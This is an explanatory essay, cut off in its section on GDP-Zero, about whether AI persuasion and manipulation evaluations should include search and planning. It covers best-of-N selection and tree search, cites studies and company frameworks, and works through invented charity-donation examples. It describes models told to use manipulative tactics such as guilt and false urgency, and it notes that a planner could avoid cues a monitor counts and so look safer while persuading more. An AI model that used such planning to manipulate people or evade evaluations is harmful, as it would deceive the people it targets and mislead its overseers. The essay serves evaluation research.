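# Should Persuasion and Deception Evaluations of AI Models Include Added Search and Planning?

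## What is being tested, and what could a test miss?

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, test them before release for abilities that could do serious harm, and some governments run their own tests. Some of these tests cover social influence, meaning whether a model can talk people into beliefs or actions, and by what means. Testers usually give the model written instructions, let it converse with a person (or with another model standing in for one) and measure what changed. People disagree about whether this set-up understates what the same model could do inside a more elaborate program.

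In a charity appeal, a model might chat with a woman who is considering a donation but doubts that her money would reach any children. The model writes one reply, perhaps with a few facts about how the charity spends its income, and the reply is sent as written. The same model, unchanged, could instead run inside a program that has it write several replies before sending any: one with the spending figures, one about a single child, and one that asks what worries her. A second copy of the model then plays the donor and answers each reply. The program sends the reply that left the simulated donor most willing to give, so the woman still sees only one message.

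*Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-Oriented Dialogue Policy Planning* (Yu, Chen and Yu, 2023) describes GDP-Zero, a system of this kind built around the April 2023 version of ChatGPT and tested on conversations about donating to Save the Children. Without training any model, the researchers prompted ChatGPT to propose the next move, play the donor and estimate progress. With ChatGPT also acting as judge, the planned reply beat the unplanned one in 59% of comparisons at the heaviest setting (fifty simulations) and in 51%, close to chance, at the lightest.

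### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Papers define persuasion, manipulation and deception differently. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), defines persuasion as any influence meant to change what a person believes or does. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening the target's reasoning, and deception is manipulation that deliberately causes false beliefs. The charity model persuades if it quotes true spending figures. It manipulates if it makes the donor feel so guilty that they stop weighing whether to give, even if every sentence is true, and it deceives if it invents a midnight deadline.

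A program that scores replies by expected donations does not take into account which of these routes a reply uses. So added search can make a model more persuasive without making it more manipulative. Yu and colleagues report that the people who talked to GDP-Zero rated it less manipulative than plain ChatGPT, 2.29 against 2.96 on a five-point scale. These ratings are weak evidence that GDP-Zero manipulates less, since people may not notice manipulation that works.

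### Can it, and does it try?

Ability is whether a model succeeds when it tries, and propensity is whether it tries. A test meant to measure one can easily measure the other instead.

Akbulut and colleagues measured how often Gemini 3 Pro tried to manipulate people and how often it succeeded. The 10,101 participants, in the UK, the US and India, marked their view on a question of public policy, finance or health on a 0–100 scale before and after either talking with the model or reading static cards. (Other trials on such scales report the shift in average agreement compared with a control group, in percentage points, or pp.) In two conditions the model had a covert goal, with instructions to use manipulative tactics in the first and not to deceive in the second. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of its replies contained a manipulative cue in the first condition and 8.8% in the second. Yet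 on policy questions the two conditions did not differ significantly in how many people changed their beliefs or acted on them, so trying harder to manipulate evidently does not always mean succeeding more often. In finance and health, the manipulative instructions did make the model more successful on some measures.

The opposite mistake is to read a refusal as an inability. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine automated persuasion tests on the same fifteen models. In one test, a model had to write a paragraph supporting a false claim, and another model then read it and answered a question. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim instead of supporting it in 64% of its paragraphs, which lowered its score. When it argued as asked, it convinced the reader 91% of the time, against a median of 63% across models. Claude Fable 5.1 refused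 every round of a game in which the model must get its partner to say a secret word without realizing it. The researchers scored refusals as zero, so that result doesn't show how well the model would play. The nine tests also ranked the models quite differently. Among the eight reliable tests, the average rank correlation was 0.25, where 1 would mean identical rankings. These results show how scores mix ability with willingness, but they show little about how people would react, because the tests used a simulated reader or partner, or an automated judge.

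A test can also measure what a model chooses to do. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) measures whether models attempt persuasion on harmful topics, but not whether they succeed. Added search mostly affects what a model is able to do. A program that picks among drafts is no use if every draft is a refusal.

### Thresholds and elicitation

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or a rule requires extra safeguards or a halt. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains several, called Critical Capability Levels, including one for harmful manipulation. Axios's *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that the 2025 wording covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviours "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes settings. Google DeepMind (2026) calls the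 manipulation level exploratory.

To find out whether a model has reached a threshold, testers need its best performance. Trying to get it through prompting, tools, surrounding software or further training is called elicitation. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques that include generating several candidate responses and choosing the best, and placing the model in a scaffold, which is software that structures its calls, memory, tools and choices. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. This comparison concerns model performance in general and does not measure persuasion.

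Under-elicitation occurs when a model scores lower on a test than it could with methods available to others. A score therefore describes a model in a particular set-up. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) propose that testers record the system's name, version, settings, tools and inference budget, which is the amount of computation it may spend on answering. So "this model is a mediocre fundraiser" means something like "this model is a mediocre fundraiser with this prompt, no tools and one draft per turn".

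More elicitation doesn't always make an evaluation more accurate. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous autonomous abilities, warns that its own elicitation guidelines can understate ability when an easily fixed weakness never shows up as a specific failure, and overstate it when testers excuse a real failure as a glitch. Persuasion evaluations seem very prone to understating ability. When a coding agent crashes, testers can see the failure, fix the cause and run it again. But a competent reply to a donor looks like a success in the transcript even if it was only the third best of five available replies.

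### The additions at issue

A search-augmented system combines a language model with a procedure that compares possible messages before sending one. In the simplest version, best-of-N selection, the language model writes N candidate messages, a reward model (a model trained to predict how well a message will work) rates them, and the program sends the one with the highest rating. This method does not simulate what happens after a message is sent.

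Lookahead judges a message by the course of conversation expected to follow it, so a question that raises no money now can score higher than a direct request if the answer makes a better request possible later. One way to look ahead is to score each candidate message with rollouts, which are simulated continuations of the conversation. Rollouts need a simulated target, a model that plays the person to be persuaded. GDP-Zero works this way, as does the planner in *A General Highly Accurate Online Planning Method Integrating Large Language Models* (2025), where language models play a patient who needs emotional support, a student of Italian and a seller holding out for a higher price.

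An opponent model is an explicit, updated estimate of what the other party knows, wants and will do. In the charity case, it might record that this donor now trusts the organisation but is short of money this month, in which case further proof of honesty would be wasted effort. A planner can use this estimate in its rollouts or without running any.

### The underestimation argument

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, point out that a test can justify confidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability only if several assumptions hold. One natural assumption is that the testers drew out most of what the model can do. The case for including search attacks that assumption, and it goes roughly like this:

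1. The threshold concerns what people can do with the model.
2. People outside the testing team can add search to it.
3. Search raises success in social tasks materially.
4. The test left search out.

Therefore the test understates the ability that the threshold concerns, possibly by enough to hide that the model has crossed it.

The argument is valid as far as I can see any argument of this looseness being valid, but each premise can fail.

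Whether the threshold concerns use by others depends on its text. Google's framework sets its levels for "models or systems" and classifies harmful manipulation as misuse, so its threshold appears to concern use by others. A rule that covered only how a company's own chatbot treats its users would not concern use by others.

Outsiders might be unable to add search if they can reach the model only through a service that detects and blocks such use, or if the search is too expensive or too slow. GDP-Zero's run time was 18 seconds with five simulations and 740 seconds with fifty. A twelve-minute delay would make a live chat unworkable but would go unnoticed in an exchange of emails.

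The case for adding search depends mostly on the claim that search materially raises success. That claim fails if the simulated target poorly predicts how real people respond, or if the plain model is already close to the limit of what conversation can achieve. In the human trial by Yu and colleagues, the average donation probability was 0.79 among 40 people who talked to GDP-Zero and 0.73 among 35 who talked to plain ChatGPT. The spread within each group was about six times that gap, and the paper does not mark the difference as statistically significant. Participants' ratings of how much the chatbot had increased their intention to donate did differ significantly. Whether a gain is material also depends on how far the model is below the threshold, since a small gain hardly matters unless the model is just under it.

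Finally, the test may already have included search. Testers can build a comparable scaffold themselves, and Google states in its framework that it aims to use scaffolding and extra inference compute in its evaluations. However, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, quotes Anthropic as acknowledging that some of its evaluations lacked best-of-N selection or prompts to reason step by step, although the company believed the resulting gap was small. Those remarks are two years old and concern dangerous-capability tests in general.

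### Who adds the search?

So far, a human attacker has added the search, bringing software, time and perhaps knowledge of the target. The AI Security Institute notes that attackers differ widely in technical skill, expertise and computing resources, so what they could add also varies. An attacker also needs a model that won't refuse the task.

A model might instead add the search itself. An agent that can run code or call other models could in principle rehearse a conversation before having it, or a model could rehearse in its own written reasoning. It would need the tools or reasoning skill to do this, as well as the propensity to use them this way. The safeguards differ depending on whether the model or an attacker adds the search. Removing an agent's access to other models limits what it can set up for itself, but doesn't stop an attacker from running a planner on a separate computer.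 Akbulut and colleagues tested the model as the manipulator and did not assess its use as a tool for producing manipulative content in wider influence campaigns. Their two conditions differ in the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, so comparing them cannot show what a planner would add, whoever used it.

### The rival positions

The most demanding position is that every serious persuasion test should include a search-augmented system, because attackers can build one from published methods. Others hold that reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in text before answering, already do the planning, so an external search program would add little. Another view is that search belongs in training. *Preference Tree Optimization* (2026) simulates conversations several turns ahead and turns the scored branches into training data, so the finished model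 might not need search during a conversation. Sceptics about simulation expect most of the gain to disappear once a real person replaces the simulated target. A less demanding proposal is to test the plain model and add a safety margin for ability the test may have missed. Alternatively, testers could use search only for tasks such as bargaining, where an early message changes which later ones can work.

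## What do current tests and safety frameworks require?

Google uses experiments with human volunteers to help decide whether a Gemini model has reached the manipulation threshold. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine such studies on Gemini 3 Pro, which show in detail how the tests work and how much effort the testers put into getting the model's best performance.

### What Google DeepMind measured

Each study paired one subject (public policy, finance or health) with one country (the UK, the US or India). The researchers split the participants about evenly between the model told to manipulate, the model told not to deceive or invent misinformation, and the information cards. The cards also argued for one side, so the studies compared a persuasive chatbot with something like a persuasive leaflet. Conversations lasted at least five exchanges.

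Participants then made choices that seemed to cost them money. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and give some or all of a bonus ($3 in the US) to a campaign group that shared their final view. In the finance studies, they split a hypothetical $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, and could then stake an extra dollar on their split. In the health studies, they chose between two supplements, typically a stronger one and a gentler one, and could trade part of their bonus for a trial supply. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and debriefed everyone at the end.

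The belief measures are all-or-nothing. Participants who started on the opposite side from the model counted as having switched if their answer crossed the midpoint of the 0–100 scale, so a move from 49 to 51 counted but a move from 5 to 45 didn't. Participants who already leaned the model's way counted as having strengthened their view if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. Readers can't calculate an average shift from the shares of participants who met these thresholds, so the results are hard to compare with trials that report percentage-point effects.

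The table shows shares of participants, calculated from the study's counts and odds ratios. The rows on switching include only people who started on the opposite side.

| Outcome | Cards | Model told not to deceive | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: switched preferred fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
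| Finance: staked the extra bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial supply | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The chatbot clearly outperformed the cards in finance. The effect on money was much smaller than the effect on opinions, though, and the difference in money is statistically significant only in finance. The rise in policy donations from 12% to 15% could be due to chance.

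How large the gaps look also depends on how good the cards were. Among people who already leaned the right way, the finance cards strengthened the preference of only 17%, while the health cards did so for 58%. Akbulut and colleagues report that manipulative instructions multiplied the odds of a strengthened preference in finance by 4.76 relative to the cards, but they acknowledge that part of this effect may be due to a weak set of finance cards.

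The health results matter most for the question of elicitation, because changing only the prompt determined whether Gemini 3 Pro beat the cards at getting people to switch supplements. When told not to deceive, the model did no better than the cards on switching and significantly worse at strengthening an existing preference. With manipulative instructions, the share who switched rose from 41% to 55%, significantly above the cards. A team that had tried only the milder prompt would have reported that the model was no more persuasive than the cards.

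Participants also found the health chatbot repetitive and less helpful than the others. The researchers suspect that the model's built-in caution about health made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. If so, the health figures may understate what someone could get from a version without that caution.

### More manipulation, but not reliably more success

An automated judge (another language model) checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. The 30.3% and 8.8% figures for the two conditions come from its counts. Despite this gap, success on policy was almost the same in both conditions.

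The particular cues may help explain this. Appeals to fear and guilt were among the most common, but participants were less likely to end up agreeing in conversations that contained them. Participants changed their beliefs more in conversations where the model cast some group as the enemy or raised doubts about their sources of information. These are correlations, and the researchers didn't correct them for the number of comparisons they made. The model might also have turned to guilt when a participant was already resisting, so the guilt may not have caused the failure.

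Even so, the pattern suggests that search could help a model choose tactics. Here, the model picked from a list in the prompt, without any feedback on which tactics worked. A search-augmented system that scored candidate messages by their expected effect would drop a tactic that put people off, as long as its scores were accurate. It might then persuade more people with fewer manipulative cues, and a test that only counted cues would rate it as safer.

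The cue counts are imprecise. The judge was right about 95% of the time on a validation set of clear examples that outside experts had labelled. It matched human raters only 57% of the time on a harder set of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. Experts agreed with the judge somewhat more than with lay people, but agreement was low overall. The difference between 30.3% and 8.8% is still probably real, since the same judge rated both conditions.

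Results also varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. They were more likely to commit money in the health and policy studies, for example, even though fewer of them had strengthened their beliefs.

### How hard did the testers push the model?

Akbulut and colleagues used only the system prompt to bring out the model's ability. They describe no selection among drafts, no lookahead and no running estimate of what the participant believed. The limitations they list are text-only conversation, one-to-one settings, the absence of real harm and the lack of highly personalised techniques. They don't mention search.

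The team did build one major component of a search-augmented system: simulated participants, with personas that varied in expertise and in resistance to the model's suggestions. They used conversations with these participants only to collect and count more examples of manipulative cues, never to choose what the model should tell a real person. Cues appeared about twice as often as with people (in 64.5% of replies under manipulative instructions), which the researchers attributed to differences in how real and simulated participants behave.

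Earlier tests also relied on prompts. An author of Google DeepMind's 2024 paper on dangerous capabilities said that its persuasion tests used minimal scaffolding. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) announces that Google DeepMind will study how audio, video, images and agentic capabilities affect manipulation. "Agentic" usually means that a model can use tools and take a series of actions, so the study could include a planner, but King doesn't commit to one.

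The company's own threshold decisions show how differently it treats other dangers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) records tests in several areas before release:

| Area | Scaffold | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack skills | A harness that prompts the model to plan and revise, with a command line, Python and web search | 10 to 200 per challenge; one success is enough |
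| Machine-learning research | METR's "Modular" scaffold | 16 per task, two hours each; the best score counts on most tasks |
| Stealth and situational awareness | Scaffolds for step-by-step reasoning and reflection | 50 per challenge |
| Manipulation | None described; instructions to persuade and a list of optional tactics | One conversation with each participant |

The testers checked whether the model could succeed at hacking at least once in up to 200 tries, with software that helped it plan. For manipulation, they measured the average performance of its first responses.

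There is a decent reason for the difference. A hacking challenge ends when the model captures a hidden string of text, so success is unambiguous and a failed attempt uses only computing time. Testers can't reset a donor who has just heard a clumsy appeal. To give a persuader 200 tries, they need a reward model or a simulated target to judge the tries before a person sees any of them, and those judgements may be wrong. Testers can still build such a setup and try it on people, as the UK AI Security Institute has done in persuasion experiments using best-of-N selection.

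The manipulation test behind the threshold decision was also much smaller than the later research. It had 610 participants, all in the UK; 421 talked to a model and 189 saw the cards. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both beat the cards on most measures, and the testers found no statistically significant difference between the two models. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than its predecessor, but Google DeepMind found no sign that this made it more effective. With groups of this size, the test could easily have missed a modest improvement.

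The company concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the manipulation threshold and was not near the "alert threshold", which is set lower to give early warning. It did not publish a number for either. It said that its decisions include a safety margin for uncertainty about threats and evaluations, and that it treats a model as dangerous enough to need safeguards whenever it can't rule out that the model has reached a threshold. This safety margin is the natural place to allow for untested search. But nobody outside the company can check whether the margin is big enough without knowing its size and how far below the thresholds Gemini 3 Pro scored.

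### A word game and a compliance test

Other developers have relied on much less evidence. The evidence on manipulation in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) comes from MakeMeSay, a game OpenAI devised. One model tries to get another to say a secret codeword within 15 turns without saying the word itself, and it loses if the other model guesses the word. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games against a version of Grok 3 Mini that did not reason before answering, compared with 13% for the older Grok 4. xAI argues that a model that does poorly on such a simple test is unlikely to pose a serious risk from advanced persuasion.

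Failing an easy test can be good evidence of inability, but only if the test is easy in the relevant way and the model was trying. Steering a chatbot towards a codeword has little in common with changing someone's mind about a charity or an investment. A refusal can also look like inability, as it did when Claude Fable 5.1 scored zero on a similar game in the study by Dementaviciute and colleagues. Refusals are a less likely explanation for Grok 4.20's score because xAI ran its version before applying safeguards. But xAI gives no refusal count, and it's odd for a newer and generally stronger model to do worse than its predecessor. Grok 4.20 may really be worse at this game, or training that made it more honest may also have made it less willing to trick others.

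Grok 4.20 also comes in two modes, one in which a single agent answers and one in which several agents work together. xAI tested the multi-agent mode for refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but it ran the manipulation test only in single-agent mode. xAI doesn't explain in the system card how the agents cooperate, so it's unclear whether they compare drafts before answering. The gap in testing exists even if no attacker adds a planner, because xAI itself ships the multi-agent mode.

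The test that Kowal, Timm and colleagues introduced measures whether a model attempts persuasion when asked. In August 2025, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus did so almost every time on controversial and conspiratorial topics, and less often on plainly harmful ones. The research organisation FAR.AI has since repeated the test on newer models and reported in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that GPT and Claude models have improved and Gemini has got worse.

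### Google's manipulation threshold

Google added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025 and kept it in version 3.1, from April 2026. A model reaches the framework's level for harmful manipulation only if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and the result is additional expected harm on a severe scale. Google doesn't put a figure on either requirement. A planner that helped a charity bot raise somewhat more money would fall far short of this level.

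Google writes that its testers "seek to apply appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations". It says the purpose is to assess the systems that people will probably build with the model, given the threats Google has identified. This is close to what supporters of search-augmented tests want. By that standard, a test should include a planner if fraudsters or propagandists will probably use one with the model. But the words "seek to" and "appropriate" leave the choice of augmentations to Google, which also judges what people will probably build. Google published the Gemini 3 Pro test under the previous version of the framework, so it doesn't show how Google will apply the current wording.

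A note elsewhere in the framework is even closer to the underestimation argument. Google accepts there that other actors may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than Google puts into assessing the risk, so its evaluations have to be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, because it doesn't expect anyone to put much more effort into that than Google does. That reason doesn't apply to manipulation, since people who run scams or influence campaigns may well try harder than a test team does. By Google's own reasoning, its manipulation tests should therefore be conservative.

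The framework is also vague about when to test again. Google carries out a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model, and repeats it for later versions with meaningful new abilities that could undermine the original safety case. Both triggers concern new models or versions, so nothing in the framework clearly requires a new test if an outsider publishes a much better planner six months after release. Google does say that it uses monitoring after release, which might detect actual misuse, to inform its assessments.

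Version 3.1 introduced a lower tier, called Tracked Capability Levels, for significant but not yet severe dangers. Google set these levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for a model's ability to evade oversight, but not for manipulation. So apart from the unpublished alert threshold, there is no formal intermediate step at which a moderately manipulative model would get extra attention. Google says it does not demand stronger security at the manipulation level because this kind of harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself.

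Much therefore depends on Google's own judgement. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a staff member at the policy institute GovAI, welcomes the update overall but criticises this reliance. Google may bring in outside experts "as needed", but the framework doesn't specify when or what they would see. It also doesn't specify who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. If someone at Google thought the manipulation test needed a planner, an outsider couldn't tell whether colleagues had considered the concern.

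### The European Code of Practice

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, is more demanding. It sets out how companies can show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to providers of general-purpose models that pose what the law calls systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, and following the code does not conclusively prove that a company has complied with the law.

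Every signatory must assess four risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories can't leave out harmful manipulation, as they could in a framework of their own. Akbulut and colleagues note that the code, like the AI Act, defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. The AI Act bans subliminal or exploitative techniques only if they cause significant harm or are likely to. An outcome-based definition fits the case for including search in evaluations fairly well, since search is directed at outcomes.

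Appendix 3.2 requires signatories' elicitation to match both what realistic misuse actors could manage and how signatories expect people to use the model. A prompt-only test therefore falls short if those actors could run a planner.

Other parts of the code support this reading. Samwald and colleagues include a recital (an introductory statement that guides interpretation of the rules) under which assessments should cover the system architecture, other software around the model and the computing power available when it runs, as far as a company can reasonably foresee them. Signatories must also gather information from sources other than tests of their own model, such as literature reviews and records of past incidents. A provider that searched the literature on persuasion would find GDP-Zero, published in 2023, and would then find it hard to argue that such a system was unforeseeable.

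But the code gives companies several ways to argue that they don't need to test search:

- Each provider writes its own risk scenarios. The code requires "appropriate" ones, without a list of attackers and their budgets. A company whose only scenario is a live chat with a lone amateur could object that a planner is too slow for it.
- Effort has to be proportionate to the risk. Running a planner with hundreds of human participants costs money, and a company could fairly ask for evidence that search helps before it pays.
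- Signatories accept that they will often need state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced one can conclusively rule out the risk. A plain model that barely persuaded anyone might not need a more elaborate test, although "conclusively" is a high bar.

Signatories also have no common numerical threshold. They define and explain their own levels of risk and send their framework to the EU's AI Office. The office gets an unredacted copy, so a regulator can ask why a scenario left out a capable attacker, which a member of the public usually can't do.

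### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI used to track persuasion as a potentially catastrophic risk, but in April 2025 it dropped the category from its Preparedness Framework and moved the issue to its usage policies and misuse investigations. In the same version, OpenAI wrote that its evaluations should approximate everything an adversary could extract from a model using the best scaffolds available. This would be a strong argument for including a planner in persuasion evaluations, but OpenAI applied the standard only to the risks it still tracked, such as biological weapons and hacking.

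Anthropic took a similar position in its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy. It recognised highly persuasive AI as a possible risk but judged that it didn't yet understand the ability well enough to make commitments. For the dangers the policy did cover, Anthropic promised enough testing to extrapolate to what realistic attackers could do. Company policy therefore already included the idea that tests should reflect an attacker's resources, but for abilities other than persuasion.

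Both documents now cover only some of the companies' commitments. According to the GovAI review, Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a separate framework to address their legal obligations in California and the EU, and Anthropic has committed to publishing Risk Reports, with outside review under certain conditions. A company that relies on the EU code has to assess manipulation even if its own policy has no threshold for it.

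| Text | Is manipulation covered? | Is scaffolding named? | Is the attacker's effort specified? | Is there a numerical threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | Yes, as an exploratory level | Yes, where "appropriate" | Loosely: the systems people will probably build | No |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Yes, for every signatory | Yes | Yes: match realistic misuse actors | No; companies set their own risk levels |
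| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | No, dropped in this version | Yes, the best available | Yes: what an adversary could extract | None for persuasion |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (October 2024) | No | Tool use and fine-tuning | Yes: extrapolate to realistic attackers | None for persuasion |

### Would any of these texts oblige a developer to test search?

None of the four texts explicitly requires a persuasion test to include search. The versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks in the table set no persuasion threshold, so they don't address the question. Google's framework permits such a test and arguably points towards one, but it commits Google only to doing what Google considers appropriate, so Google would be unlikely to break that commitment by leaving search out.

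Of these frameworks, only the EU code could create an obligation, and it would be conditional. For example, a provider's scenarios might include a fraud ring that sends fake charity appeals by email. The ring could use a planner, because email allows long delays, the ring has money for computing, and published papers explain how a planner works. If that planner made the ring more successful with real people, testing only a prompted model would not match a realistic misuse actor. The provider would have to include search in its tests, or show by some other means that search could not raise the model's risk above an acceptable level.

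Each step in that chain can be disputed, but the most important dispute is factual. A provider could argue that planners have outperformed plain models mainly in tests with simulated donors and automated judges, and that an attacker with a good prompt would do just as well with people. If that's true, the provider's prompt-only test already matches what an attacker could do, and the code gives the provider no reason to do more. But if trials with people showed a clear gain from search, the provider would struggle to defend that test as the state of the art.

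## How does a planner attached to a language model choose what to say?

A planner can beat a good prompt only if it sometimes sends a message that the model alone would not have sent. Most published systems look for such messages with some version of the same loop:

1. The language model proposes several things to say next. These can be finished messages or just kinds of move, such as an appeal to evidence or a question.
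2. A simulated target answers each one, and the imagined conversation may run on for a few more turns.
3. The program scores where each imagined conversation ended up, for example by estimating the chance of a donation.
4. It sends the message with the best prospects.
5. The real person replies. The program adds that reply to the transcript and starts again.

The planner doesn't have to predict a whole conversation correctly, because it plans again after the real donor replies. If the simulated donor asks about overheads but the real one asks about tax relief, the next round of planning starts from the question about tax relief.

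| Step | Best-of-N selection | Tree search | Opponent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | N finished messages | Kinds of move, and messages that carry them out | Messages, offers or questions |
| Simulate | Nothing | Continuations, with more effort on promising moves | Likely answers under each guess about the person (some systems skip this) |
| Score | A reward model rates each message | Estimated success at the end of each branch | Expected success, or expected information |
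| Choose | Highest rating | Usually the move the search tried most often | Highest expected score |
| After the real reply | Extend the transcript | Extend the transcript and search again | Also revise the estimate of what the person wants |

Best-of-N selection, which the UK AI Security Institute has tested on people in a large trial, can still take some account of how a conversation will develop. If its reward model was trained on how whole conversations ended, it might rate a good question highly without simulating any answers. A reward model trained only on people's immediate reactions would probably underrate the question.

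### When the best-looking reply loses

Suppose a donor has just said that she isn't sure about giving. The model proposes three replies: a story about one child, the charity's spending figures, and a question about what is holding her back. The program simulates four ways she might answer each one and estimates, after each answer, the chance that she would give if asked then. The model then writes one follow-up to each answer, the simulated donor answers again, and the program makes a new estimate. The numbers here are invented.

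| Reply | Chance of giving after one answer | Average | Chance of giving after two answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story about one child | 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.40 |
| Spending figures | 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.50 |
| Question | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.60 |

A program that looks one answer ahead sends the story, which works briefly before the donor's doubts come back. If it looks two answers ahead, it sends the question instead, because three of the four simulated donors name a worry that the follow-up can address.

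The result depends heavily on the simulated donor. If real donors find the question intrusive, and the two 0.7s should be 0.2s, the question's average drops to 0.35 and it becomes the worst of the three replies. Lookahead helped here only because the simulated donor responded to the question as real donors would.

### How the cost grows

Looking one answer ahead in this example takes 27 calls to a language model: 3 to write the candidate replies, 12 to simulate the answers and 12 to score them. Looking two answers ahead and scoring only at the end takes 51, because the program must also write a follow-up and simulate a second answer in each of the 12 simulated conversations. In general, with m candidate replies, r simulated conversations (rollouts) for each and d simulated answers per rollout, the program makes m + 2mrd calls. Best-of-three selection would take 6 calls, 3 to write the candidate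 replies and 3 to rate them.

These rollouts take fairly little compute because the model writes only one follow-up to each answer. If that follow-up is poor, a good opening can look bad. A more thorough program would compare three follow-ups at every point and simulate four answers to each, so every extra turn would multiply the number of endings by 12.

| Answers ahead | Calls with one follow-up each | Calls with three follow-ups each |
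|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 27 |
| 2 | 51 | 339 |
| 3 | 75 | 4,083 |
| 5 | 123 | 588,147 |

Choosing a single reply to one hesitant donor this way would take 588,147 calls. That is impractical, so a planner has to decide which branches to leave unexplored.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search makes that decision as it goes along. The computer scientist Rémi Coulom, who wrote a program for playing Go, coined the name in 2006, and the method later became famous through programs that combined it with neural networks. The tree begins with the present situation and grows by one step in each simulation. A simulation has four phases:

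- Selection: starting from the present situation, the program follows branches that it has already explored, choosing at each fork by a rule that weighs past results against how little it has tried each option.
- Expansion: when it reaches a situation it hasn't explored, it adds the possible next actions to the tree.
- Evaluation: it estimates how promising the new situation is. Older programs often played the game out to the end at random, while newer ones usually ask a model for an estimate.
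- Backing up: it passes the estimate back along the path it took, updating the average result and the number of visits for every action on the way.

Many current systems use a selection rule known as PUCT. *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) credits it to Rosin in 2011, with later refinements by Silver and colleagues. At each fork the program takes the action with the highest value of

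Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Here s is the situation, which in a dialogue is the conversation so far, and a is an action the program could take next. Q(s,a) is the average result of the simulations that took action a in situation s. P(s,a) is the prior, the probability a model gave the action before any search. N(s) is the number of times the program has visited situation s, and N(s,a) is the number of times it chose action a there. The constant c sets how much the program favours exploring over repeating what has worked.

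The second term is a bonus for actions that look plausible but that the program has rarely tried. An action's bonus shrinks as the program keeps choosing it, since N(s,a) is in the denominator. The bonus for the other actions rises slowly as the total number of visits grows.

In the invented example, suppose the program has run eight simulations from the current situation, with c set to 1. The model assigned the highest prior to telling the story, so that option has received most of the visits.

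| Reply | Prior P | Visits N(s,a) | Average Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 0.5 | 5 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| Spending figures | 0.3 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Question | 0.2 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.73 |

The next simulation tries the question, although the story has the higher average. If it ends with an estimate of 0.65, backing up that estimate raises the question's visits to 2 and its average to 0.55. The question now also has the higher average, and the planner will run more simulations of it until its results get worse.

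An older rule, UCT, has no prior. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes it as balancing an action's win rate against its "newness". The prior matters more in conversation than it might in a simple game, because a language model's probabilities already give a decent indication of which replies make sense, and a planner limited to ten or twenty simulations can't waste many on silly ones. PUCT's bonus also grows faster than UCT's as visits accumulate. *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025) describes that change as a heuristic that researchers justified theoretically only afterwards.

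When the simulations run out, the program usually takes the action with the most visits. *AlphaViT* (2024) describes this for AlphaZero, a program that plays board games. An action collects many visits only by doing well repeatedly. Choosing the action with the highest average would be riskier, because one lucky simulation could give a weak action the top score.

### How GDP-Zero plans a charity appeal

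This method suits board games because a given move always leads to the same position, but a donor can answer the same sentence in very different ways. If the program stores one odd simulated answer in its tree, everything it plans from that answer onward may be useless.

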